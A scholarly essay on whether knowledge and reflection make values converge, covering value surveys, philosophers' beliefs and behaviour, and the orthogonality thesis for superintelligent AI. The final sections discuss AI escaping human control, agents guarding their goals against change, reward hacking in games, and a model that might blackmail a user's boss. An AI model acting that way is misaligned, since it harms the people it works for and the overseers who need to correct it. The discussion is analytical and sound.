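The survey did not measure how much people knew or how well they reasoned, so it does not show that better-informed people diverge. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location. If someone condemns divorce because she believes that God forbids it, either she or her critics may be relying on a mistaken belief about God. A defender of convergence can therefore argue that mistaken beliefs explain the disagreement on many of the questions where countries moved furthest apart.

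A growing gap can also be a stage on the way to agreement. Suppose two countries both rate divorce at 0.1, and over forty years one moves to 0.9 while the other stays the same. The gap grows from 0 to 0.8. If the second country then makes the same change, the gap disappears, but a survey that ended after forty years would have recorded only divergence. Hong Kong could be an example, since it is moving in the same direction as Canada, but more slowly. Pakistan's answers about obedience fit this pattern less well, because they moved in the opposite direction from Australia's.

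### The trend towards liberal values

Michael Huemer thinks that most of the world has been becoming more liberal for millennia. In a 2016 article that Hassan discusses, he defines liberalism as recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing unwarranted coercion and violence. He argues that beliefs about slavery, war, torture, execution, colonisation and votes for women have become more liberal, that the change has sped up in the last two centuries, and that it affects "virtually every country on Earth".

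Huemer explains the trend by saying that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this. He thinks humans can know some moral truths through reason, as they know mathematical truths, and see them more clearly as they overcome their biases. He doubts that critics of realism can explain the trend without a string of coincidences, since opinion on so many issues has moved in the same direction. He adds that critics who treat moral divergence as evidence against realism must accept convergence as evidence for it.

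The World Values Survey only partly supports the trend he describes. Average answers in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more liberal on the questions where countries diverged most, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed. But the survey covers only forty years, a short part of the history he describes, and it began after nearly every state had abolished slavery.

Hassan accepts Huemer's history for the sake of argument but denies that reasoning must have caused the change. Rulers can reward people for adopting their values. For example, non-Muslims in Islamic states could avoid a special tax by converting, and their descendants gradually came to hold the new norms sincerely. Tenth-century Danes had political reasons to accept Christianity, because the Germans threatened them. People may also want a shared rule without minding much which one, just as a football team needs matching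 shirts but can play equally well in red or blue.

These causes explain particular changes better than they explain a long trend in one direction. David Brink, another realist, points out that when people have reflected on practices such as slavery, they have almost always moved from approval to disapproval. Hassan replies that a trend can have a direction without leading to the truth. He cites Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that oppressed people came to value equality and compassion out of resentment, because these values protected the weak and restrained the strong. If equality protects most people, they have a reason to extend it to one area of life after another, whether or not it is objectively good. Shaun Nichols suggests a different cause, that norms survive better when they suit human emotions.

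Hassan claims only that these explanations are possible, but that is enough to show that the trend alone does not establish that people are discovering moral truths. Huemer's worry about coincidences is also weaker than it looks, because the changes were not independent. The countries that abolished slavery and extended the vote traded with each other and shared books, and in many cases one governed another. A single cause could have affected dozens of countries and several issues at once.

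Historians could make progress by studying who changed their minds and what they lost by it. A slaveholder who freed his slaves after reading an argument against slavery, even though it made him poorer, is much better evidence that reasoning can change values than a government that banned slavery under pressure from a foreign navy. But the argument might have persuaded him partly by arousing pity for the slaves. If Nichols is right that norms spread because they suit human emotions, the same argument might have no effect on a species that understood it perfectly but felt no pity.

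## Whether knowledge and reflection bring people closer together

Societies differ in so many ways besides knowledge that comparing them tells us little about how knowledge affects values. Professional philosophers are a more useful group to study. They know the main arguments about morality and have practised spotting bad reasoning, and those who specialise in ethics have spent years on questions that most people consider only briefly. No philosopher is close to being "sufficiently knowledgeable" by any plausible standard, but if learning and reflection draw people towards the same values, we might see some sign of it among philosophers.

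### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from the autumn of 2020 that asked philosophers around the world which views they accepted or leaned towards. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question was about normative ethics, which studies what makes acts right or wrong. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, attracted 37%. Deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, attracted 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, attracted 31%. Some people chose more than one theory; 25% chose only virtue ethics, 20% only deontology and 21% only consequentialism.

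Philosophers agreed much more about some practical questions:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Are there moral facts? | Realism, 62% | Anti-realism, 26% |
| Does nature matter apart from people? | Yes, 51% | No, 42% |
| Eating animals | Permissible, 48% | Vegetarian or vegan, 45% |
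| Does moral judgement bring a motive? | Internalism, 41% | Externalism, 39% |

The two sisters with the valley would therefore each find plenty of philosophers on their side.

The agreement about abortion and capital punishment is hard to interpret, because philosophers also resemble one another in other ways. Two thirds of the respondents were atheists, nearly half were American, and of those asked about politics, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism. Theism had a strong negative correlation with thinking abortion permissible (−0.65), so some of the remaining disagreement about abortion may depend on a disagreement about whether God exists. Defenders of convergence look for explanations of this kind, which trace a moral disagreement to a factual one. It is harder to think of a fact that would settle the dispute between deontologists and consequentialists.

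Philosophers have studied the arguments for the strong claim more closely than almost any other group, and most remain unpersuaded by the premises. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 19% favoured a Kantian account of practical reason, compared with 39% for an Aristotelian account and 31% for a Humean one, and 70% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. These results don't show that the Kantians are wrong. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer them as a guide to the truth, because they say it is not clear that philosophy tends to converge on it. But if some argument would persuade anyone who reasoned well, a philosophical education is evidently not enough to make most people recognise it.

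Specialists do not clearly agree with each other more than their colleagues do. Among respondents who chose at least one of the listed theories, 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology, compared with 37% of everyone else. Specialists in metaethics were more likely than others to accept non-naturalism (39% against 29%), the view that there are moral facts of a kind that science does not study. But they were also more likely to accept expressivism (16% against 11%), which contradicts non-naturalism and treats moral judgements as expressions of attitude.

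### Eleven years of argument

Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys of philosophers, using answers from about a hundred similar departments in each round and counting only people who chose a single view. Support for deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and support for consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2% (PhilPapers, *2009 and 2020 articles*).

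One way to measure disagreement from these figures is the chance that two philosophers, picked at random from those who chose exactly one of the three theories, chose different theories. This chance is one minus the sum of the squares of the three shares. It was 66% in both 2009 and 2020, and the maximum for three theories is 67%. On this measure, these philosophers were almost as divided as they could be, and remained so after eleven years of argument.

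New members might have hidden convergence among individuals, but the survey also followed people who answered both times. The chance that two of them picked at random disagreed rose slightly, from 65% to 66%, mainly because consequentialism, the most popular of the three theories among them in 2009, lost support. Most changes in this group were small, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds.

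More people gave some other answer in 2020, including combinations of theories. This increase is poor evidence of a move towards a synthesis, because the 2020 form also made it easier to choose several answers. Support for moral realism rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. On moral motivation, externalism overtook internalism, rising from 30% to 33% while internalism fell from 35% to 30%. If externalists are right, the strong claim loses the easiest way of connecting moral judgement to conduct.

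### The same cases in a different order

Careful people may disagree because they begin with different intuitions about particular cases. The strong claim would face a bigger problem if a person's intuitions depended on something as trivial as which case she happened to consider first, because she might then reason well and still reach different conclusions depending on the order.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants read versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone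 pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Everyone read Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Most of the change was in the ratings of Switch, which rose on average from 3.2 to 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone seem to have judged Switch more harshly to be consistent.

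The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other people. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem were no less affected, nor were those who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

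Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection helps. They told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over each case. They were less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% against 54%), so the instructions affected their judgements. But the order of the cases influenced them as much as the other participants.

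Wording also had a large effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Of the philosophers whose first scenario described the results as deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those whose first scenario described the same results as lives saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Factual error is an unlikely explanation, since both descriptions give the same facts. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that experts on this effect would presumably have known that the numbers were exact.

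This experiment followed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), which had found order effects of similar size in philosophers and non-philosophers. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, other studies have since confirmed these findings. Bourget and Chalmers also found an order effect in their survey. Among philosophers who would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people, 84% would turn the trolley if asked about that first, but only 67% if asked about the footbridge first.

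The effect may be unusual, however. Bourget and Chalmers chose nine other pairs of related questions, including one that paired the footbridge with normative ethics, and found no reliable order effect in any of them. General principles may also be steadier than judgements about cases. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. In 2015 it did not, with 59% accepting the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. But the cases they read still affected their views on another principle. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

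Someone who wants her principles and her judgements about cases to fit together has to start with some of each. If she read Push first, she may disapprove of diverting the boxcar and look for a principle that explains why. Longer reflection might correct this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed by the order of the cases, and they don't expect it would change the answers of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote famous papers on the trolley problem. A minute or two of thought is a poor test of what years of reflection can do, but many of the philosophers in the experiment had already thought about such cases for a long time.

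### What ethics professors do

The strong claim also requires people to act on their moral judgements. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011 manuscript; final version 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects, all at universities in five American states. About 58% of the professors contacted replied. The questionnaire asked what they thought of various kinds of conduct and then asked about their own. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of the answers, for example by sending the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

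| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Think it good to donate blood regularly | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Think it bad not to answer students' emails consistently | 83% | 83% | 85% |
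| Average replies to three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists also held stricter views about charity. Only 9% said that a typical professor need not give anything, compared with 25% of professors outside philosophy. Among those who named a percentage of income, ethicists suggested 5.9% on average and non-philosophers 4.8%. But among those who gave anything in 2008, ethicists reported giving 3.7% of their income and non-philosophers 3.6%.

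People's descriptions of their own conduct are not very reliable. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student's email and had certainly received all three test messages, only 31% answered all three. Some professors later suggested that they had taken "student" in the question to mean one whose name they recognised. Among people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when the figure should have been at most 14%. Ethicists showed this bias to the same degree as the others.

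In all three groups, people who thought eating meat was bad were less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal, though overall more than a quarter of those who condemned it had. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it, compared with 51% of the rest. The share of ethicists who condemn it is 41 percentage points higher than among these professors, so if judgement made the same 28-point difference to ethicists, their overall rate of eating meat would be about 11 points lower. The observed difference was 8 points. Moral judgement may well influence conduct, then, but too weakly for a large difference in opinion to produce more than a modest difference in behaviour.

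Schwitzgebel and Rust compared how highly professors valued voting with official records of how often they voted. The two were clearly connected only among ethicists (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for non-philosophers), and the three groups voted about equally often overall. For keeping in touch with one's mother, attitude and conduct matched best among philosophers who were not ethicists, and professors outside philosophy reported the most contact.

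*The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust's later review of their research, concludes that ethicists' average conduct is indistinguishable from that of comparable professors. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* reports that Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the American study at German-speaking universities. They again found that ethicists had stricter attitudes but generally behaved no differently, except that German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

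In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) regard such results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has substantial power over moral opinion and conduct. The challenge is clearer for conduct than for opinion, because opinions did differ, in some cases a great deal. One possibility they raised in 2011 was that reflection leads people to moral truths without changing what they do. The results for charity and blood donation fit this if the stricter views are correct. Of the four links in the strong claim, reflection would then have improved people's judgement, and the failure would lie in their motives or their control over their conduct.

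Stricter opinions are not necessarily more uniform either. Ethicists were more united than non-philosophers about giving a tenth of one's income to charity, which 89% of them and 73% of non-philosophers called good, but they were more divided about whether regularly eating meat is bad. Two ethicists picked at random would have a 48% chance of disagreeing about it, compared with 31% for two non-philosophers, because most non-philosophers saw nothing wrong with it. This division could be temporary, if some ethicists have simply changed their minds sooner than others. It could also persist after reflection because people weigh the interests of animals differently. The questionnaire didn't measure what the professors knew about farming, so it can't show whether ethicists objected because they had learned more facts or because they gave the same facts more weight.

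### Who studies ethics

Comparisons between ethicists and other professors assume that the ethicists would resemble the others if they had not studied ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge this assumption and call it plausible to a first approximation. But people choose what to study. The clearest reason for caution is in the philosophy of religion, where Bourget and Chalmers found that 78% of specialists believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may persuade people that God exists, but it is at least as likely that believers are more interested in the arguments. Similarly, a student who already worries about animals may be more likely to take a course in ethics and then become an ethicist.

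Selection could also hide a real effect of studying ethics. If people who find it hard to behave well are unusually drawn to the subject, studying it might improve them until they behave like everyone else. A comparison of averages would then show no difference.

People also choose whether to answer questionnaires. Professors who ignored Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey replied to slightly fewer of the test emails than those who completed it (1.6 against 1.8), so the respondents were probably a somewhat more conscientious group. In the PhilPapers survey, men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to take part. Correcting for specialism and gender changed few of the results by more than three percentage points, but the researchers could not correct for characteristics of non-respondents that they did not know about.

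Random assignment removes the first of these problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly chose which participants received the instructions to reflect, so the participants' earlier interests cannot explain the result. But researchers can randomly assign people to reflect for a minute much more easily than throughout a career.

### From human experts to the threshold

A defender of the strong claim can reply that this evidence doesn't concern sufficiently rational and knowledgeable agents. Ethicists know little about most of the sciences, get tired, protect their reputations and have only a few decades to work. An agent that knew everything they know, remembered all of it and checked every argument for errors might see at once which of them was right. On this view, ethicists disagree because they lack the ability to settle their questions, just as medieval astronomers lacked the means to measure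 the distance to the stars.

The reply is reasonable, but if experts are too far below the threshold for their disagreement to count against the strong claim, their agreement about capital punishment is equally weak evidence for it. A trend could count as evidence. If people disagreed less and less as they learned more, one might extrapolate to agents who know far more than any human.

Evidence that knowledge and reflection bring people's values closer together should come from cases where people are randomly assigned to learn more, since those who choose to learn may already be alike. The learners should begin with opposed values and move towards each other. Learners with different teachers should also move towards the same values, because a class can become more uniform just by adopting its teacher's opinions. People's conduct should become more similar along with their opinions.

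The gap must also shrink towards zero, and it is hard to tell early on whether it will. Suppose that support for closing a bay to fishing is 40 percentage points higher among conservationists than among fishermen. Both groups attend a course on fish stocks, and the gap falls to 30 points. This first drop doesn't show whether further courses would close the gap. If every further course removed a quarter of the remaining gap, it would fall to 22.5 points, then to about 17, and eventually to almost nothing. But if each course reduced the gap by half as much as the one before, it would fall to 25, then to 22.5, and never below 20.

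One would expect the second pattern if the dispute is partly about facts and partly about values. The courses would correct mistaken beliefs about how fast the fish breed, but some people would still care more about the fish and others more about the village. Researchers could distinguish the patterns by recording the groups' forecasts as well as their opinions. If the forecasts had become identical and the gap in opinion had stopped shrinking, more information about fish would be unlikely to close it. That would weaken the extrapolation considerably, although the defender could still hope that better moral reasoning would close the gap.

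The evidence from philosophers doesn't show a trend toward agreement as knowledge and reflection increase. Disagreement about normative ethics stayed near its maximum for eleven years, and making people reflect briefly did not make their judgements depend less on the order of the cases. Ethicists agree with one another more than other professors do about charity, but less about meat. Because all these people are human, even the steady disappearance of their disagreements would mainly support a weak convergence claim.

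The defender might reply that agreement comes suddenly at the threshold, just as water stays liquid when it cools from 20 degrees to 10 but freezes at zero. A flat trend among human experts is compatible with such a change. But we expect water to freeze because we have seen it happen, and nobody has yet observed an agent that everyone would agree is above the threshold.

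## Whether more intelligent artificial agents would correct their goals

Some engineers hope to build a superintelligence, an artificial system whose abilities far exceed ours in almost every field. It might be the first agent that everyone agrees is above the threshold. If its designers gave it a foolish final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the strong claim implies that it would realize the goal was foolish and want something better.

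### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more intelligent artificial agents would not necessarily correct their goals. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, with a few minor exceptions. For example, a system with very little memory could not have a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he argues that an agent could have any amount of this skill and use it only to count grains of sand.

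The orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom says it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire for something else or never form those beliefs. Its mind might also be so unlike ours that it contained nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and that understanding them might compel an agent to act on them. His thesis could still be true, because an agent could plan perfectly while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. He similarly argues that Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays may be irrational but isn't necessarily unintelligent.

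So the orthogonality thesis and the strong claim can both be true if reasoning "well enough" requires that other faculty. But the strong claim would then cover only agents that have the faculty, so someone who knew only that a system was excellent at prediction and planning could not use the claim to forecast what the system would do. Bostrom chose the narrower concept of intelligence because a system that is not fully rational could still be very powerful.

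### Building an agent with any goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show that capable agents can exist with almost any goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that collects as much reward as possible in whatever environment it meets. The design works with any reward, so the agent can pursue any goal whose achievement someone can measure. Although no physical computer could run AIXI, Armstrong imagines giving an agent like it the task of designing a realistic machine that will pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible.

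This thought experiment assumes part of what it is meant to prove, since a defender of convergence may say that an efficient paperclip maximiser is as impossible as a largest prime number. Armstrong gives a better argument, in which a powerful and truthful being threatens to destroy everyone in a human society unless they achieve some pointless goal. The society would surely pursue the goal with great skill. Its members would care about the goal only as a means of survival, but the society as a whole would act like an intelligent agent with that goal.

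Armstrong then applies the same idea to machines of roughly human ability. A program could have two parts, one whose goal is to survive and another that measures progress towards some other goal and punishes or erases the first part whenever progress stops. Engineers could also copy a person's mind, and human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Or they could build what he calls an anti-agent, whose only aim is to frustrate somebody else's plans.

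For superhuman machines, he relies mainly on the idea of an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A machine of ordinary ability could ask the Oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and then take that option. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that the Oracle would also be above the threshold, so it would care about morality and refuse to help. Armstrong accepts that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must say that nobody can build an Oracle. But any superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions to choose between them. The defender must explain why engineers could never separate this ability from the agent's values, and nothing about prediction itself seems to prevent them from doing so.

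Armstrong also points out that if convergence were true, designers would fail to build a superintelligence that kept their goal, even if they knew about the danger and tried everything to avoid it. He questions why such failures would make the resulting goals more alike than the intended ones, since accidents and programming errors could just as well make them more varied.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against an overly strong form of convergence, on which all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. Even if very few combinations of intelligence and motive are impossible, which may be true, it doesn't follow that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any motive. This objection is fair if someone uses Armstrong's argument to estimate how common dangerous goals will be. It doesn't support the strong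 claim of convergence, which is at least as strong as the one he attacks. Armstrong himself says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build, and that real designers will aim at a narrow range of goals. He warns designers that intelligence will not supply good goals by itself.

### Learning what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, replies that Bostrom's own assumptions make an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. Even the goal of making paperclips leaves open whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. If a paperclip has to be useful, there must be people left with papers to clip, and the paperclip maximiser is much less threatening. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the agent will have to learn what its goal is.

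Bostrom has discussed letting an agent weigh different guesses about its true goal. If it thought there was a 30% chance that staples count as paperclips, it would value a staple at 0.3 of a paperclip until it learned more. But learning a final goal seems impossible. If an agent changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen answers that an agent can improve its goals by making them cohere with each other and with its beliefs. In Petersen's view, coherence can guide the agent but is too formal to be a goal itself.

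He thinks this search for coherence would lead towards ethics:

1. An agent's goals must cohere over time. If they changed every Tuesday, it would keep undoing its own plans.
2. Programs can copy and rewrite themselves, so for them there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The agent must therefore make its plans cohere with those of all its successors.
3. The agent will see that it is itself the successor of the humans who designed it, and will consult their purposes in working out its own.
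4. Those humans inherited purposes from other people, and again no sharp line separates one chain of inheritance from the next.
5. The agent will end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

If this is right, the agent only needs a goal complicated enough to require interpretation, and doesn't have to start with any concern for others.

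An agent can use other people's purposes as evidence without adopting them. A lawyer reading a will may study the dead man's letters to find out which house he meant by "the cottage", without caring whether the man's nephew inherits it. Similarly, an agent built to maximise paperclips might study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip". If they meant something that people use to hold papers together, the agent has a reason to keep some people using paperclips, but no reason to care whether they enjoy it.

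The lack of sharp lines doesn't establish equal concern either. A farmer can prefer to plant in the valley even though nobody can say exactly where the mountain ends and the valley begins. Even an agent that did consider everyone's goals might have more than one coherent way to combine them, just as Ines and Tomas combined the same two desires differently. Petersen himself doubts that coherence alone is enough, because Gibbard's Caligula seems very coherent.

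Petersen admits that his argument fails for an agent with a simple goal that its designers could specify completely. For example, they might specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and ask for as many as possible. He suspects that such a goal might be too simple to produce real intelligence, but says that otherwise "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. That is high enough to affect how much to spend on preventing disasters, but far too low to support a prediction that they will all be ethical.

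### General reasoning and moral truth

A moral realist can argue for convergence without relying on any claim about how goals get their content. To gain much power, an artificial agent would need to know calculus and understand that no bachelor can be married, and it can't learn such things by observation alone. If it can discover mathematical and logical truths by reasoning, the realist sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths that way too. A realist can add that natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people have used them to criticise desires that evolution gave them.

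On this view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves very little. We can also imagine a brilliant scientist who understands everything except that species evolve, yet we would expect a machine that reasoned well in general to accept evolution once it had seen the evidence. Engineers also usually train modern systems rather than writing in a goal and protecting it from the rest of the program, and the motives that training produces may be open to revision.

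This argument makes it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence would understand moral philosophy very well. The comparison with mathematics gives less reason to expect that it would reach the correct view. An agent that makes mistakes in calculus can discover them when its bridges collapse, but an agent that thinks suffering doesn't matter may never see a prediction fail as a result. Contradictions can reveal errors in pure mathematics, but an agent with mistaken values may have no contradiction to find, because reversing a consistent set of preferences gives another consistent set. The realist could answer that some moral truths are obvious to anyone who considers them carefully, but that assumes they would be obvious to a mind without our emotions, which is the point in dispute.

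### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that those who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The usual argument, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by the word. If so, the argument does not show that a machine we could not control might have any goal.

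Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. A machine that surpassed us in every respect should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who doubts this must think that the machine could not reflect on its goals, could but wouldn't, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act accordingly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that an intelligent agent could reflect on its goals but would rarely revise them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would usually keep its original goal. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and regards it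 as useful to agents with almost any final goal.

The tendency has exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures the maximiser and can read its program. The stronger machine promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser accepts because doing so yields the most paperclips. The reasoning that led it to change its final goal was flawless but purely instrumental, and did not concern the worth of ecosystems.

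This explains how a superintelligence could have everything we normally call intelligence and still keep a terrible goal. Humans may change their goals more often because they don't know exactly what they want. But Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable goals of this kind. His opponents could be right if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but thinks we should give it some probability.

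Even if a more intelligent agent adopted the correct morality, the result might not be good for us. If that morality requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to replace human bodies with something that produces more pleasure from the same matter. Häggström points out that such an agent could be perfectly moral and still cause our extinction.

### Several places to end up

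Häggström also considers a possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, that lies between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. As agents reflect, their goals might change until they settle on one of a few final sets of goals, depending on the goals they started with. If the orthogonality thesis is true, agents could settle on almost any goals, while if the Tall Order is true, they would all settle on the same ones.

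A simple model shows how this could happen. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to the welfare of others, and suppose that each round of reflection changes w by

w(1 − w)(w − 0.4).

An agent that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.525 and then on towards 1, while one that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.279 and then on towards 0. An agent that starts at exactly 0.4 stays there. The first two agents apply the same rule correctly, but reflection moves them further apart.

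The model is invented, and nobody knows whether real reflection works like this. But it shows that someone can agree with Müller and Cannon that intelligent agents would reconsider their goals and still reject the strong claim. If real reflection does work like this, the starting point matters greatly in practice. As Häggström says, designers would have to find out which resting points are good and start the machine close enough to one of them.

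### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung thinks that many critics of the orthogonality thesis confuse moral reasoning with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone else at working out what it ought to do, without wanting to do it. So he doesn't think the thesis depends much on whether intelligence and moral reasoning develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that they may, because learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation could depend on each other. Even then, a superintelligence might use its moral understanding only to predict what people will do.

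Dung argues that internalism, which ties moral judgement to motive, wouldn't protect us from harmful artificial agents even if a strong version of it were true. Internalists know that some people can discuss morality expertly and feel no pull towards it. They say that such a person isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because he uses the word "wrong" only to mean what others call wrong. They can likewise say that a machine that states "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips has not sincerely judged that killing is wrong, but this doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

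An internalist could answer that the machine lacks some moral knowledge, and so isn't sufficiently knowledgeable. But if the only evidence for this is that the machine isn't motivated, then what counts as sufficient knowledge depends on the agent's values.

Dung sees some evidence for the orthogonality thesis in how engineers train many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them, and the training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Engineers can choose very different rewards and get systems that are good at earning each of them. For example, systems trained to get a high score in a video game sometimes collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its makers intended, and becoming more skilled doesn't stop them from pursuing points.

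Dung acknowledges that this evidence is limited. A video game requires a narrow set of skills, and it is an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of difficult real problems whatever reward it was trained on. A system's final goal is also harder to identify if its developers trained it in some other way. He concludes that a good argument against the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent cannot acquire certain abilities unless it already has certain goals.

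### Whether thinking requires values

Heylighen (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He says that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities rather than recording everything equally. Organisms therefore use their values to judge what is relevant.

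Without such a guide, Heylighen argues, an agent would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so there are about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways to play a game of 60 turns. A reply of 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. Heylighen infers that an agent would never get anything done if it first built a neutral model of the world and then scored every option by the number of paperclips it produced. Researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of knowing what to ignore.

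Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid the problem by learning from billions of documents which words plausibly come next. Those documents reflect the values of the people who wrote them, so Heylighen thinks the models absorb human values along with the knowledge. He says that a language model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

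Heylighen is right that intelligence needs shortcuts, but the shortcuts need not be moral. Müller and Cannon mention programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games far better than any human. These programs don't examine every possible game, and their only goal is to win. Relevance also depends on an agent's goals. A burglar walking down a street notices the locks, while an architect notices the roofs, and each ignores a great deal.

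Human writing also probably doesn't make harmful plans as improbable as Heylighen suggests, since novels, histories and court records contain many of them. He says that users can sometimes get around the safeguards in language models, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train models not to do such things, but the need for that training suggests that absorbing human knowledge isn't enough to prevent them.

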